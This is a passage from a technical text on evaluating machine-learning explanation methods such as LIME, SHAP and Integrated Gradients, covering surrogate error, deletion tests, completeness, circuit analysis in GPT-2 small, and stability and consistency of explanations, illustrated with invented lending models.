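Rank correlation can also overstate how closely a surrogate matches the model. A surrogate that put every applicant's risk of default at a tenth of the model's estimate would have a perfect rank correlation, but it would approve everyone at the simulated lender's 23% threshold.

All three measures compare outputs but do not check the reasons behind them. In the Lending Club data, for example, a surrogate could use the instalment where the model uses the loan amount and still match the model's output on every loan.

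### Three regions in which to measure the error

According to the LIME sheet, an author should measure the surrogate's error near the input, near the closest decision boundary (where the model's decision changes), and over the whole data set. The sheet gives no values, which would depend on the model, the data and LIME's settings.

A second invented model shows why the three errors differ. It predicts a 40% risk of default for anyone earning less than $30,000 and a 10% risk for anyone earning more than $40,000, and the risk falls steadily between those incomes. With a threshold of 23%, the decision changes at about $35,700. The applicant earns $20,000.

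A flat surrogate that always outputs 40% has no error near this applicant. It correctly implies that a small raise would not help her, but it does not show that income matters at all. In a surrogate fitted around the decision boundary, risk falls by 3 percentage points per $1,000 of income. This is exactly right near the boundary and shows her what would change the decision, but extending the line to her own income puts her risk at 70% rather than 40%. A straight line fitted to the whole data set would slope more gently and be somewhat wrong almost everywhere.

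*s-LIME* (2022) describes a case in which LIME's narrow neighbourhood, with $\sigma = 0.1$, put almost all the weight on the input itself, and the surrogate predicted a constant. A very small error near the input may therefore mean only that the neighbourhood was too small to contain anything worth explaining.

With its default settings, LIME tends to have the opposite problem. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on artificial data shaped like two half-moons and used LIME to explain three predictions. The surrogates' decision boundaries had similar slopes, although the random forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. The researchers then measured how well each surrogate's classifications matched the random forest's within spheres of various sizes around each point. The match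 was worse in small spheres than in large ones, so explanations meant to be local described the model better globally than locally.

Laugel and colleagues attribute this to how widely LIME samples tabular data, which lets features that matter everywhere hide those that matter only near the applicant. Their alternative searches outward from the input until it finds a point where the decision changes, then fits the surrogate to new points sampled around that point. On credit data, this raised the average local match from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood raised it only to 0.70, and made the match slightly worse on tennis data.

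The LIME scores on the credit data had a standard deviation of 0.21, so even an accurate average is weak evidence about the explanation a particular applicant receives. Measuring at the boundary also requires choosing where on the boundary to measure. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) points out that the nearest boundary point may not be enough, because the boundary can pass close to the input in several directions.

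### Deletion tests

Researchers test SHAP by removing the features with the highest scores and seeing how the output changes, to check whether those features matter to the model. Comparing the sum of the scores and baseline with the model's prediction cannot expose an error, because the two are equal by construction.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the standard deletion test for images in 2018. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking until no original pixels remain. The model's confidence is then plotted against the share of pixels removed. If the pixels that matter most to the model's output are ranked highest, confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose there are only three features, and confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as they are removed. The average of the four readings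 is 0.3. Removing the same features in reverse order, as a poor ranking would, might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.64.

The insertion test instead starts from an image made up entirely of the neutral value and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps for each test, with the data set's average colour as the neutral value. It also reports a faithfulness correlation, which requires no ranking. The researchers remove 100 random groups of features, each about 5% of the total, and correlate the drop in the prediction with the sum of the group's scores.

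Deletion belongs to a family of tests that Dembinsky and colleagues traced to 75 publications. Whether a high deletion score is good depends on the version of the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how likely a deletion is to flip the predicted class, so a high score is good. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) also treats a high score as good, but it describes the standard test, in which a low score is good. A deletion score on a fact sheet is therefore hard to interpret unless the author states which direction is better.

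### How the replacement value affects the score

The tester's choice of replacement value can determine which explanation scores best. The amount of Loan 1 would look important if the tester replaced it with the overall average, but irrelevant if the tester replaced it with the amount expected for similar approved applicants.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens even with linear models. If the tester replaces features with zeros, methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, including Integrated Gradients, get the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds uniform random noise instead, methods that report the weights alone get the best score. An explanation can therefore score well partly because it shares the tester's assumption about what removing a feature means.

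A comparison of more than 15 attribution methods used a standard image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on whether removed pixels were replaced with a single colour, noise or a shuffled part of the image. Someone could therefore favour a particular method by choosing the replacement.

Replacement also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a third of a photograph's pixels are turned grey, the model's confidence may fall because the image is strange. Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could exploit this by selecting the pixels whose removal disrupts the image most, whether or not the model relied on them. Tables have the same problem. If a tester gives Loan 1 an average amount but leaves its instalment unchanged, the loan could not exist at the given interest rate and term, so the model's output is hard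 to interpret as evidence about a real applicant.

Picard and colleagues found that the insertion test ranks methods more consistently than the deletion test, but for a bad reason. The insertion test starts with an image made up only of replacement values, and they report that 80% of the score builds up while the images are still highly unnatural. It therefore favors methods that make the image look normal again in the fewest steps. In the deletion test, 80% of the score builds up while the images still resemble the training data.

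A good replacement would remove the information in a region without making the image unnatural. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed information well produced stranger images. Many of the supposedly empty images were not neutral, because the classifiers still confidently assigned them to a class. The researchers improved the trade-off by generating an image for each model, designed to leave the model's last internal layer inactive. This requires access to the model's internals, which someone testing a lender's model from outside would not have.

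*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and scores each method with two different replacements. If the ranking changes, readers at least know that it depends on the replacement. Another option is to retrain the model on data without the features, so that inputs lacking them are no longer unfamiliar, but the result then describes a different model from the one that made the decision.

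Features that duplicate each other distort deletion tests, just as they distort permutation importance, so a correct explanation can score poorly. Even a good score reflects only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion tests don't check whether the model used the same internal process for the altered image as for the original.

### Coverage completeness

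Sokol and Flach define completeness as how well an explanation generalises, and their suggested measure is the support set: the number of cases to which the explanation applies, divided by the total. This is coverage completeness. It is easiest to calculate for explanations in the form of rules. The lending model that approves only when A and B are both high allows several:

| Rule | Applicants covered | Right for those covered |
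|---|---|---|
| Both high: approve | 25% | 100% |
| A high: approve | 50% | 50% |
| A low: refuse | 50% | 100% |
| A or B low: refuse | 75% | 100% |
| Anyone: refuse | 100% | 75% |

For an approved applicant, shortening the rule from "both high" to "A high" doubles the number of cases it covers but makes it wrong for half of them. The shorter rule still looks better if judged only by its support set. An author who reports coverage should therefore also report how often the explanation is correct for the cases it covers. Sokol and Flach suggest checking whether an explanation remains correct for similar people in several groups.

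Soundness and coverage conflict when a model is too complicated to state in full and the explanation has to leave something out. By contrast, suppose a model approves applicants if features A and B are both high and refuses everyone else. Stating that whole rule covers every applicant without error. Even the partial rule "refuse if A is low" is always right, and it covers as many applicants as "approve if A is high", which is wrong when B is low.

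Whether to sacrifice soundness or completeness then depends on the reader. Sokol and Flach cite Eiband and colleagues, who object to the advice to put completeness first because the right choice varies with the application. A developer looking for broad patterns might tolerate a rule that is sometimes wrong, but an applicant whom the lender refused despite a high A would learn nothing true about her case from the rule "A high: approve".

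An attribution has no stated conditions, so nobody can count the cases to which it applies. The LIME sheet states that LIME explanations are not complete, because they are specific to one sentence, image or row of data. A lender could still apply one applicant's surrogate to other applicants and measure the error, but the sheet recommends this under soundness, as the error over the whole data set. The same number could therefore go under either U1 or U2, and two authors might well choose differently.

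Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" for a much easier requirement, that a method return some explanation for every case. SHAP meets this requirement for any applicant whose prediction it can score, whether or not the explanation would hold for anyone else.

### Whether counterfactuals are complete

Sokol and Flach write that ordinary counterfactuals "prioritise completeness over soundness" because they are always specific to one data point. By their own definitions, this seems to be the wrong way round.

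A lender tells an applicant with a high A and a low B that the model would have approved her if her B had been high. The lender can confirm this by running the model on the changed application, so the explanation is sound. But it does not generalise to all 500 applicants with a low B. It is true for the 250 whose A is high, while the other 250 would still be refused. If the lender adds "given that your A is high", the statement is always right but covers only a quarter of all applicants. A counterfactual's specificity to one data point therefore limits its completeness but not its soundness. The LIME sheet likewise gives specificity as the reason LIME is not complete.

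The remark is also wrong under other readings. Kulesza and colleagues used "completeness" for how much of a system an explanation describes, and a counterfactual describes a single change. The definition of soundness can include truthfulness about the whole model, and one counterfactual conveys little about that, but this would not make it complete. The most likely explanation is that Sokol and Flach swapped the two words. The error matters because a designer who relied on the remark and followed the advice to put completeness first would choose counterfactuals for a property they lack.

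They add that the weakness comes from how people have implemented counterfactuals. A designer could look for changes that work for many people. "Raise both A and B to high" would reverse the decision for all 750 refused applicants, but 500 of them already have one high feature and need to raise only the other. The explanation covers more people but is less parsimonious (U11) for those 500.

### Additive completeness

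In the literature on attributions, completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states this as an axiom for Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

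$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

For images, the baseline is often all black. If the network's output for a black image is close to zero, the scores approximately add up to the prediction. SHAP has the same property, called local accuracy.

In the lending model, take an applicant with both features high and a baseline with both low. Raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and raising both takes it to 1. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can arrive:

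$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$$

The scores sum to 1, the prediction minus the baseline, so additive completeness holds. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if we replace the model with the product $A \times B$, which matches the model at all four combinations. Along the line from both inputs low to both high, the product's derivative with respect to A equals B, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5.

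The property constrains only the total, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which also sum to 1, would satisfy it even though the two features play identical roles. The total also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average over all 1,000 applicants, the baseline prediction is 0.25, each feature gets 0.375, and the scores correctly sum to 0.75.

The baseline determines whether SHAP's explanation is useful to the refused applicant with a high A and a low B. If both features are low in the baseline, her prediction and the baseline prediction are both 0, and SHAP gives each feature a score of 0. These scores are complete in the additive sense, but they do not show that she was refused because of her low B. If the baseline is the average applicant, A gets 0.125 and B gets −0.375, which correctly identifies B as the reason for the refusal.

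Additive completeness also does not measure coverage. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it for an applicant with both features high, whether or not any other applicant resembles her. Citing SHAP's proof under U2 in a fact sheet would therefore not address that requirement.

### Completeness of circuits

Researchers who study the internals of language models use "completeness" in another sense. They look for circuits, the sets of internal components responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and this difference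 averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, a procedure called a knockout. The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance, a difference of 0.46. They call this closeness faithfulness, and it corresponds to soundness.

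A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose that a different lender approves applicants if either A or B is high, and that an applicant has both. An explanation that mentions only A is true, because a high A is enough. But if A becomes low, the explanation no longer predicts approval, while the model still approves her because of B. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit $C$ to keep behaving like the model $M$ when the same components $K$ are missing from both. With $F$ for average performance, a complete circuit keeps this difference small for every subset $K$ of its components:

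$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output, but knocking out all three reduced performance by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. A deletion test would have wrongly suggested that the original three hardly mattered.

The researchers included the backup heads in their circuit, but it was still incomplete. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and a step-by-step search for the worst case. The random subsets and groups produced only small differences, but the search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit. Faithfulness alone would have favoured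 this simpler circuit, although it was the worse explanation, since random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete.

Because nobody can test every subset, some later researchers define completeness differently. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls. In the version of the lending model where approval requires both A and B, removing A alone prevents approval, so a circuit containing only A counts as complete even though A could not produce an approval by itself. In the version where either feature is enough, a complete circuit must contain both. Faithfulness, by contrast, requires both features in the first version and only one in the second. Chen and colleagues therefore disrupt components in a working model, which finds all the parts that must act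 together, and also restore components in a disrupted model, which finds all the alternatives.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backup heads directly. They measure how much each head matters with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by the increase. Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. These figures cover only the removal of the three main heads, so they are not comparable with the worst case of 3.09 that Wang and colleagues found.

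Another ranking reduced the incompleteness further, to 0.18. It used only each head's importance after the removal, so it favoured heads that had been important all along. When Gong and colleagues knocked out the heads selected this way together with the three main heads, the effect on the model was much less like that of knocking out the known backups. The circuit with the better completeness score was therefore less accurate about which heads take over.

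## Stability when the same explanation is computed again

If an applicant asks a lender twice why it refused her, she should get the same reasons both times, provided that neither the model nor her application has changed. Sokol and Flach call an explanation method that does this stable, and they include stability in S3, explanation invariance. The rest of S3, which they call consistency, covers similar inputs and separately trained models. Their check for stability is to run the method repeatedly on one input, which is easier than measuring soundness because it only requires comparing the explanations with each other.

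### Where randomness enters LIME

LIME fits its surrogate to a random sample of altered copies of the input, so two runs use different data. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explain in *S-LIME* (not the similarly titled *s-LIME* of 2022) that feature selection then magnifies this difference. The Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet accounted for. If two features are almost equally correlated with it, a slightly different sample can change which one enters the explanation.

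For images, the algorithm that divides a picture into patches may be a second source of randomness. Two runs can then score different patches, which leaves no common list of features to compare. Text does not have this problem because a message always contains the same words.

For tables, the extra randomness comes from the value the software draws within each bin. Two copies with identical bins can have different incomes and so get different predictions. The LIME fact sheet describes this draw as uniform, but *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) both describe a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin.

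Sokol and colleagues point out that a programmer can avoid this step by sampling actual incomes before sorting them into bins. The samples must then be close to the applicant, because the bins no longer help make the explanation local.

### SHAP and permutation importance

SHAP's formula has no random step, so the model, the input and the background data together determine exactly one score for each feature. Any variation between runs comes from the software's approximations. Tree SHAP, a version for decision trees and ensembles of them, calculates the scores exactly from the structure of the trees, so repeated runs agree. For other models, software can evaluate every subset of features if there are few enough subsets, as with the loan model's 4,096. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026), the variance is zero once every subset is included,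 as long as the method for estimating each subset's value stays fixed.

With more features, Kernel SHAP usually evaluates a random selection of subsets, so its scores can vary between runs by an amount that depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the features' contributions simply add up, the estimate is exact once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the scores. Kernel SHAP scores on the log-odds scale would therefore not vary for the logistic regression that refused Loan 1, given the usual treatment of missing features. Models whose features interact, as they do in most tree ensembles, have no such guarantee.

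Permutation importance varies between runs because the shuffling is random, but averaging over several shuffles reduces the variation. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, the blood measurement s5 scored 0.028 higher than body-mass index. If the results of single shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.05 for both columns, one shuffle of each would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time, and averages of 30 shuffles would do so in less than 2% of runs. Giving every row every other row's value in turn would remove the randomness, but with 1,000 rows this takes 999,000 predictions per column.

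### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the variance of each feature's coefficient across runs, but it has to be read alongside the coefficients. A standard deviation of 0.02 hardly matters if the top two features have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.10, but it can easily reverse their order if the coefficients are 0.11 and 0.10.

Other measures compare the lists of selected features. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, define a Variables Stability Index (VSI) for $m$ runs that each select $p$ features. With $\mathcal{F}_\alpha$ for the set of features that run $\alpha$ selects, the index is the average share of features that two runs have in common:

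$$\text{VSI} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{\alpha < \beta} \frac{|\mathcal{F}_\alpha \cap \mathcal{F}_\beta|}{p}$$

Suppose that three runs return {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. Any two runs share two of their three features, so the VSI is 0.67. Many researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either run. Any two runs here contain four different features between them, so the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. A fact sheet that reports a figure for "overlap" should therefore name the formula.

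Whether 0.67 is a good score depends on how many features the model has. If it has four, any two sets of three must share at least two, so 0.67 is the lowest possible score, and choosing three at random would give 0.75 on average. If the model has 100 features, random choice would give an average of only 0.03. In general, random choice gives an average VSI of $p$ divided by the total number of features.

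Visani and colleagues' second index is the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI). It uses a 95% confidence interval for each feature's coefficient in every run that selected the feature. The feature's score is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and the CSI is the average score over all features. (The printed formula for overlap has a union sign where the explanation requires an intersection.) In the example, A appears in all three runs and has three pairs, while B, C and D have one pair each. If the intervals overlap in every pair except one of A's, the scores are 0.67, 1, 1 and 1, and the CSI is 0.92.

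Overlap is a lenient test. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2 in one run, with an interval from −1 to 5, and −2 in the next, with an interval from −5 to 1. The intervals overlap, so the pair counts as stable, although the feature raises the predicted risk in the first run and lowers it in the second. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, the intervals from two runs will overlap more than 99% of the time, however few altered copies LIME uses. A high CSI therefore means that the runs differ by no more than their estimated sampling error, which may still be large.

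Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 credit records from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on 20 features, ran LIME ten times on a customer whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, and kept the seven most important features each time. The explanations agreed when the neighbourhood width and regression penalty were well chosen, but each run gave a different explanation when they were poorly chosen. The calculation took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a fact sheet could easily include these figures under S3.

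### The cost of more samples

Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size. If $s$ is the variability that a single altered copy contributes to an estimate, the standard error with $n$ copies is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many copies. If a coefficient has a standard error of 0.04 with 1,000 copies, reducing it to 0.02 takes 4,000, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 16,000. Each copy requires another prediction from the model.

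*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's explanation of an image settles towards a limit as the number of copies grows. For an error of at most $\epsilon$ with high probability, it is enough for $n$ to be of the order of

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2}$$

multiplied by a logarithmic term and a factor that depends on the model's largest output. Here $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The first factor is the square-root rule again. The others show how quickly the guarantee weakens: doubling the number of patches multiplies the bound by at least 128, and narrowing the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. A bound in *GLIME* (2023) grows exponentially, by a factor of more than 16 for each additional feature. These are numbers of copies that are certain to be enough, and far fewer may do in practice, but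 neither bound gives a user a practical sample size.

In a narrow neighbourhood, only a few copies carry much weight, so the surrogate depends heavily on which ones LIME happens to draw. A wide neighbourhood gives steadier coefficients but can make the explanation less sound, because the surrogate may describe the model's general behaviour instead of its behaviour near the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) optimises the width to find the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough locally, as measured by the surrogate's $R^2$. The user has to decide how close that fit must be.

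### Early experiments with LIME

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and within each region three of the eight features determined the outcome, so the researchers knew which features LIME should select. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model on the data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the three features it selected each time.

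The features LIME selected varied between runs. They were also often wrong, because LIME tended to choose features that separated the regions over those that mattered within them. For one point, reducing the spread of the altered copies to a tenth led LIME to select the correct features.

With real data, the results depended on the case. For a classifier that separated electronics messages from cryptography messages, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs on one message, but chose uninformative words for another. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy partly because they varied little. That reasoning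 calls for caution, because in their tests on artificial data, the features LIME selected most often were frequently not the ones that mattered locally.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far down the list of top features repeated explanations agree. They explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest for breast cancer 20 times, with 1,000 altered copies per run. The average Jaccard index was 0.61 for the first feature, 1.0 for the first two together, because the same two features swapped places between runs, and 0.59 for the first five. Agreement was much lower on a much larger problem, where a neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treated as 600 features. The Jaccard index for the top five was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

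### Measurements from 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a method that assigns random scores 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four data sets. They estimated the distribution of each feature's score over the runs and measured how much the distributions overlapped. An explanation is k-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all sufficiently separate.

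For a random forest, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run on two of the data sets. On the other two, its k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% and 96% of the inputs. DiCE was much less stable, and on one data set the random scores did at least as well as DiCE for 82% of the inputs. A low k is not always a fault, because a good method should not separate two features that matter equally to the model.

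SHAP did less well in a test on business processes. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) studied models that use the sequence of events so far to predict how a process, such as a hospital case, will end. They took ten correctly predicted cases from each of 22 data sets and ran each method ten times with different random seeds. For a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96. Kernel SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the data sets, and its VSI ranged from 0.23 to 1.0 on the other ten.

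On the seven completed data sets with at most 26 types of event, SHAP's VSI was never below 0.78, and it was higher than LIME's on five of them. On the three with more than 300 types, LIME seems far more stable:

| Types of event | LIME: VSI | LIME: share of events in explanation | SHAP: VSI | SHAP: share of events in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 319 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 380 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
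| 396 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

LIME's advantage largely disappears when one takes the size of the explanations into account. Yaacov and colleagues added events in order of importance until they were enough to reproduce the prediction, then calculated the VSI for the resulting sets rather than for a fixed number of top features. LIME's sets contained most of the events in a case, and two random selections of 89% of the events would share about 89% of their members. LIME's scores in the table are therefore close to chance, while SHAP's are low but above chance.

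For the neural network, LIME also became less stable as cases grew longer, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between its VSI and average case length. For a gradient-boosted tree model, the correlation was only −0.16. A stability result for LIME on one type of model may therefore not hold for another.

The choice of patches matters just as much for images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier's predictions for scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with patches from Quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, two algorithms designed for natural images, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid of rectangles. The number of patches probably accounts for part of the difference, since the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when the researchers combined boxes around the text with increasingly fine grids.

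The grid did better than Quickshift and SLIC on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test, so its explanations were more stable but not clearly sounder. Telnoff and colleagues kept the patches the same between runs, so their figures exclude any randomness in the segmentation. Rerunning the whole procedure could give less agreement.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a higher figure for LIME from ten runs on each of 100 images, again with fixed patches. The average Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree, was 0.889. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. But the figure covers only the ten patches with the largest average scores, so it is weak evidence that LIME was more stable on these images than on the scanned documents.

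### Fixed seeds and deterministic sampling

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. Every run then uses the same altered copies and returns the same explanation. Sokol and colleagues consider fixing the seed the only way to guarantee reproducible explanations when the sampling is random.

A fixed seed hides the variance without reducing it. Suppose the three runs in the earlier example came from seeds 1, 2 and 3. A lender that always used seed 1 would report A, B and C every time, and the applicant would never learn that D belonged on the list as much as B or C. An author who fixes the seed should first measure the variation across many seeds and report it under S3.

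Another approach replaces the random copies with real cases. DLIME, a variant from 2019, selects training examples by clustering and a nearest-neighbour search. Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where there are few training examples, and it needs access to the training data. *ITL-LIME* (2025) adds real cases from a related data set. Its Jaccard index was 100% on every data set and model tested, compared with 79% for standard LIME in one setting. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many other variants that sample more selectively.

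A deterministic method gives the same explanation every time, even if that explanation is wrong. For example, a program could give every applicant the same explanation, that the decision depended on income, loan amount and credit history, without running the model. Its variance would be zero and its VSI would be 1. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a stable LIME explanation may also be far from the model's actual behaviour. Soundness (U1) therefore has to be measured separately from stability, for deterministic methods as well as random ones.

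### Stopping rules

Drawing more samples does reduce the variance, but the user needs to know when to stop. The LIME fact sheet notes that there was no guidance on the minimum number. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides this with a statistical test. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up that a new sample would probably give the same order. If not, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again:

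$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

Here $Z_{p_n}$ is the observed lead divided by the amount it would typically vary between runs, and $Z_\alpha$ is the value the test requires, which is 1.645 at the 5% level. If 1,000 copies give a $Z_{p_n}$ of 1, the next attempt uses about 2,700 copies, and if they give 0.1, it uses about 270,000. When two features are exactly equal, no sample is large enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

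For the breast cancer prediction, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index for the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85. For the two sepsis patients, the index rose from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. However, S-LIME could use up to 10,000 copies for the breast cancer prediction and 100,000 for the sepsis patients, while standard LIME had 1,000. The comparison shows that using more copies helps, but not that S-LIME is more stable than standard LIME with the same number of copies.

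Similar rules exist for SHAP. The package described in *shapr* (2025) evaluates some subsets of features, estimates the variance of the scores by resampling, and adds more subsets until the variance is small enough. When it explains several predictions together, it applies this threshold to the median prediction, so it can stop while the scores of nearly half the applicants still vary more than the threshold allows.

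*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests the order of the top features directly. On the BRCA data set, one of its procedures could not settle the top two features for enough test cases, so the researchers used training cases instead. For one comparison of error rates, they selected 30 inputs on which both procedures had reached an answer. These error rates leave out the hardest cases, so a fact sheet that quotes them should also state how often the procedure failed to reach an answer.

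## Consistency across similar inputs and retrained models

Suppose a lender refuses two applicants who differ only in income, by $10. Most people would expect both to receive much the same reasons. They might also expect an applicant's reasons to stay the same if the lender retrains its model on the same data. In S3, Sokol and Flach use the word "consistent" for both expectations. If a method doesn't meet them, they ask its designer to investigate how the model's configuration influences the explanations.

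### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast explanations change between similar inputs. Let $E(x)$ be the list of scores that a method gives for input $x$. For each neighbour $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$, they divide the change in the scores by the change in the input. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest of these ratios:

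$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The printed formula has "argmax", which would return the neighbour instead of the ratio. If a neighbour is 1 unit away and its scores differ by 1, its ratio is 1. If another neighbour is 0.5 units away and its scores differ by 1.5, its ratio is 3, so the estimate is at least 3.

Nobody can try every neighbour, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimisation program to search for the worst one. If the search misses it, the estimate is too low. Categories such as the purpose of a loan cannot change by a tiny amount, so for such data they compared each case with real cases nearby.

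They set no threshold for a good result and used the estimate only to compare methods. Even comparisons require care because the ratio depends on the units, and can change a thousandfold if the tester measures income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Randomness between runs also inflates the ratio. If two LIME runs on the same applicant differ by 0.02, a neighbour 0.001 away can produce a ratio of 20 even though the model treats both applicants alike. A tester should therefore fix the random seed or average many runs before calculating the ratio.

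### LIME and SHAP on similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with two features. The explanations for neighbouring points were similar when the classifier was linear but varied considerably when it was a small neural network. With random forests trained on standard data sets, they found pairs of almost identical cases with clearly different explanations.

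They then compared seven methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. A little random noise barely changed the predicted probabilities but changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive, which the researchers attribute to the way it scores whole patches of pixels. Gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, were more stable overall, but their explanations also changed. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an altered copy that looked the same to a person and changed the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The gradient explanations of the two images were very different.

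In their 2020 fact sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach state that nobody had studied the consistency of the method's explanations. For similar inputs, this was already wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had presented their results at a 2018 workshop, and Zhang and colleagues had summarised them. Sokol and Flach cite Zhang and colleagues, as well as another paper from the same workshop. They may have meant what their template calls stability, since the same entry recommends a fixed random seed "to ensure consistency", but Zhang and colleagues had studied that too. The statement could be right only about retrained models, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not test.

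Later measurements also favour SHAP over LIME on this property. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a method called LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to provide reference explanations. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz estimates for both models, while LPI did best on measures based on the top five features. LIME seemed the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the reference, so choosing a method by consistency alone would have ruled out the most accurate one.

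The results also depend on how the tester alters the input. Conti and colleagues report a study by Pawlicki in which shuffling feature values affected SHAP's explanations more than inserting medians or adding random noise did.

### Similar inputs that need different explanations

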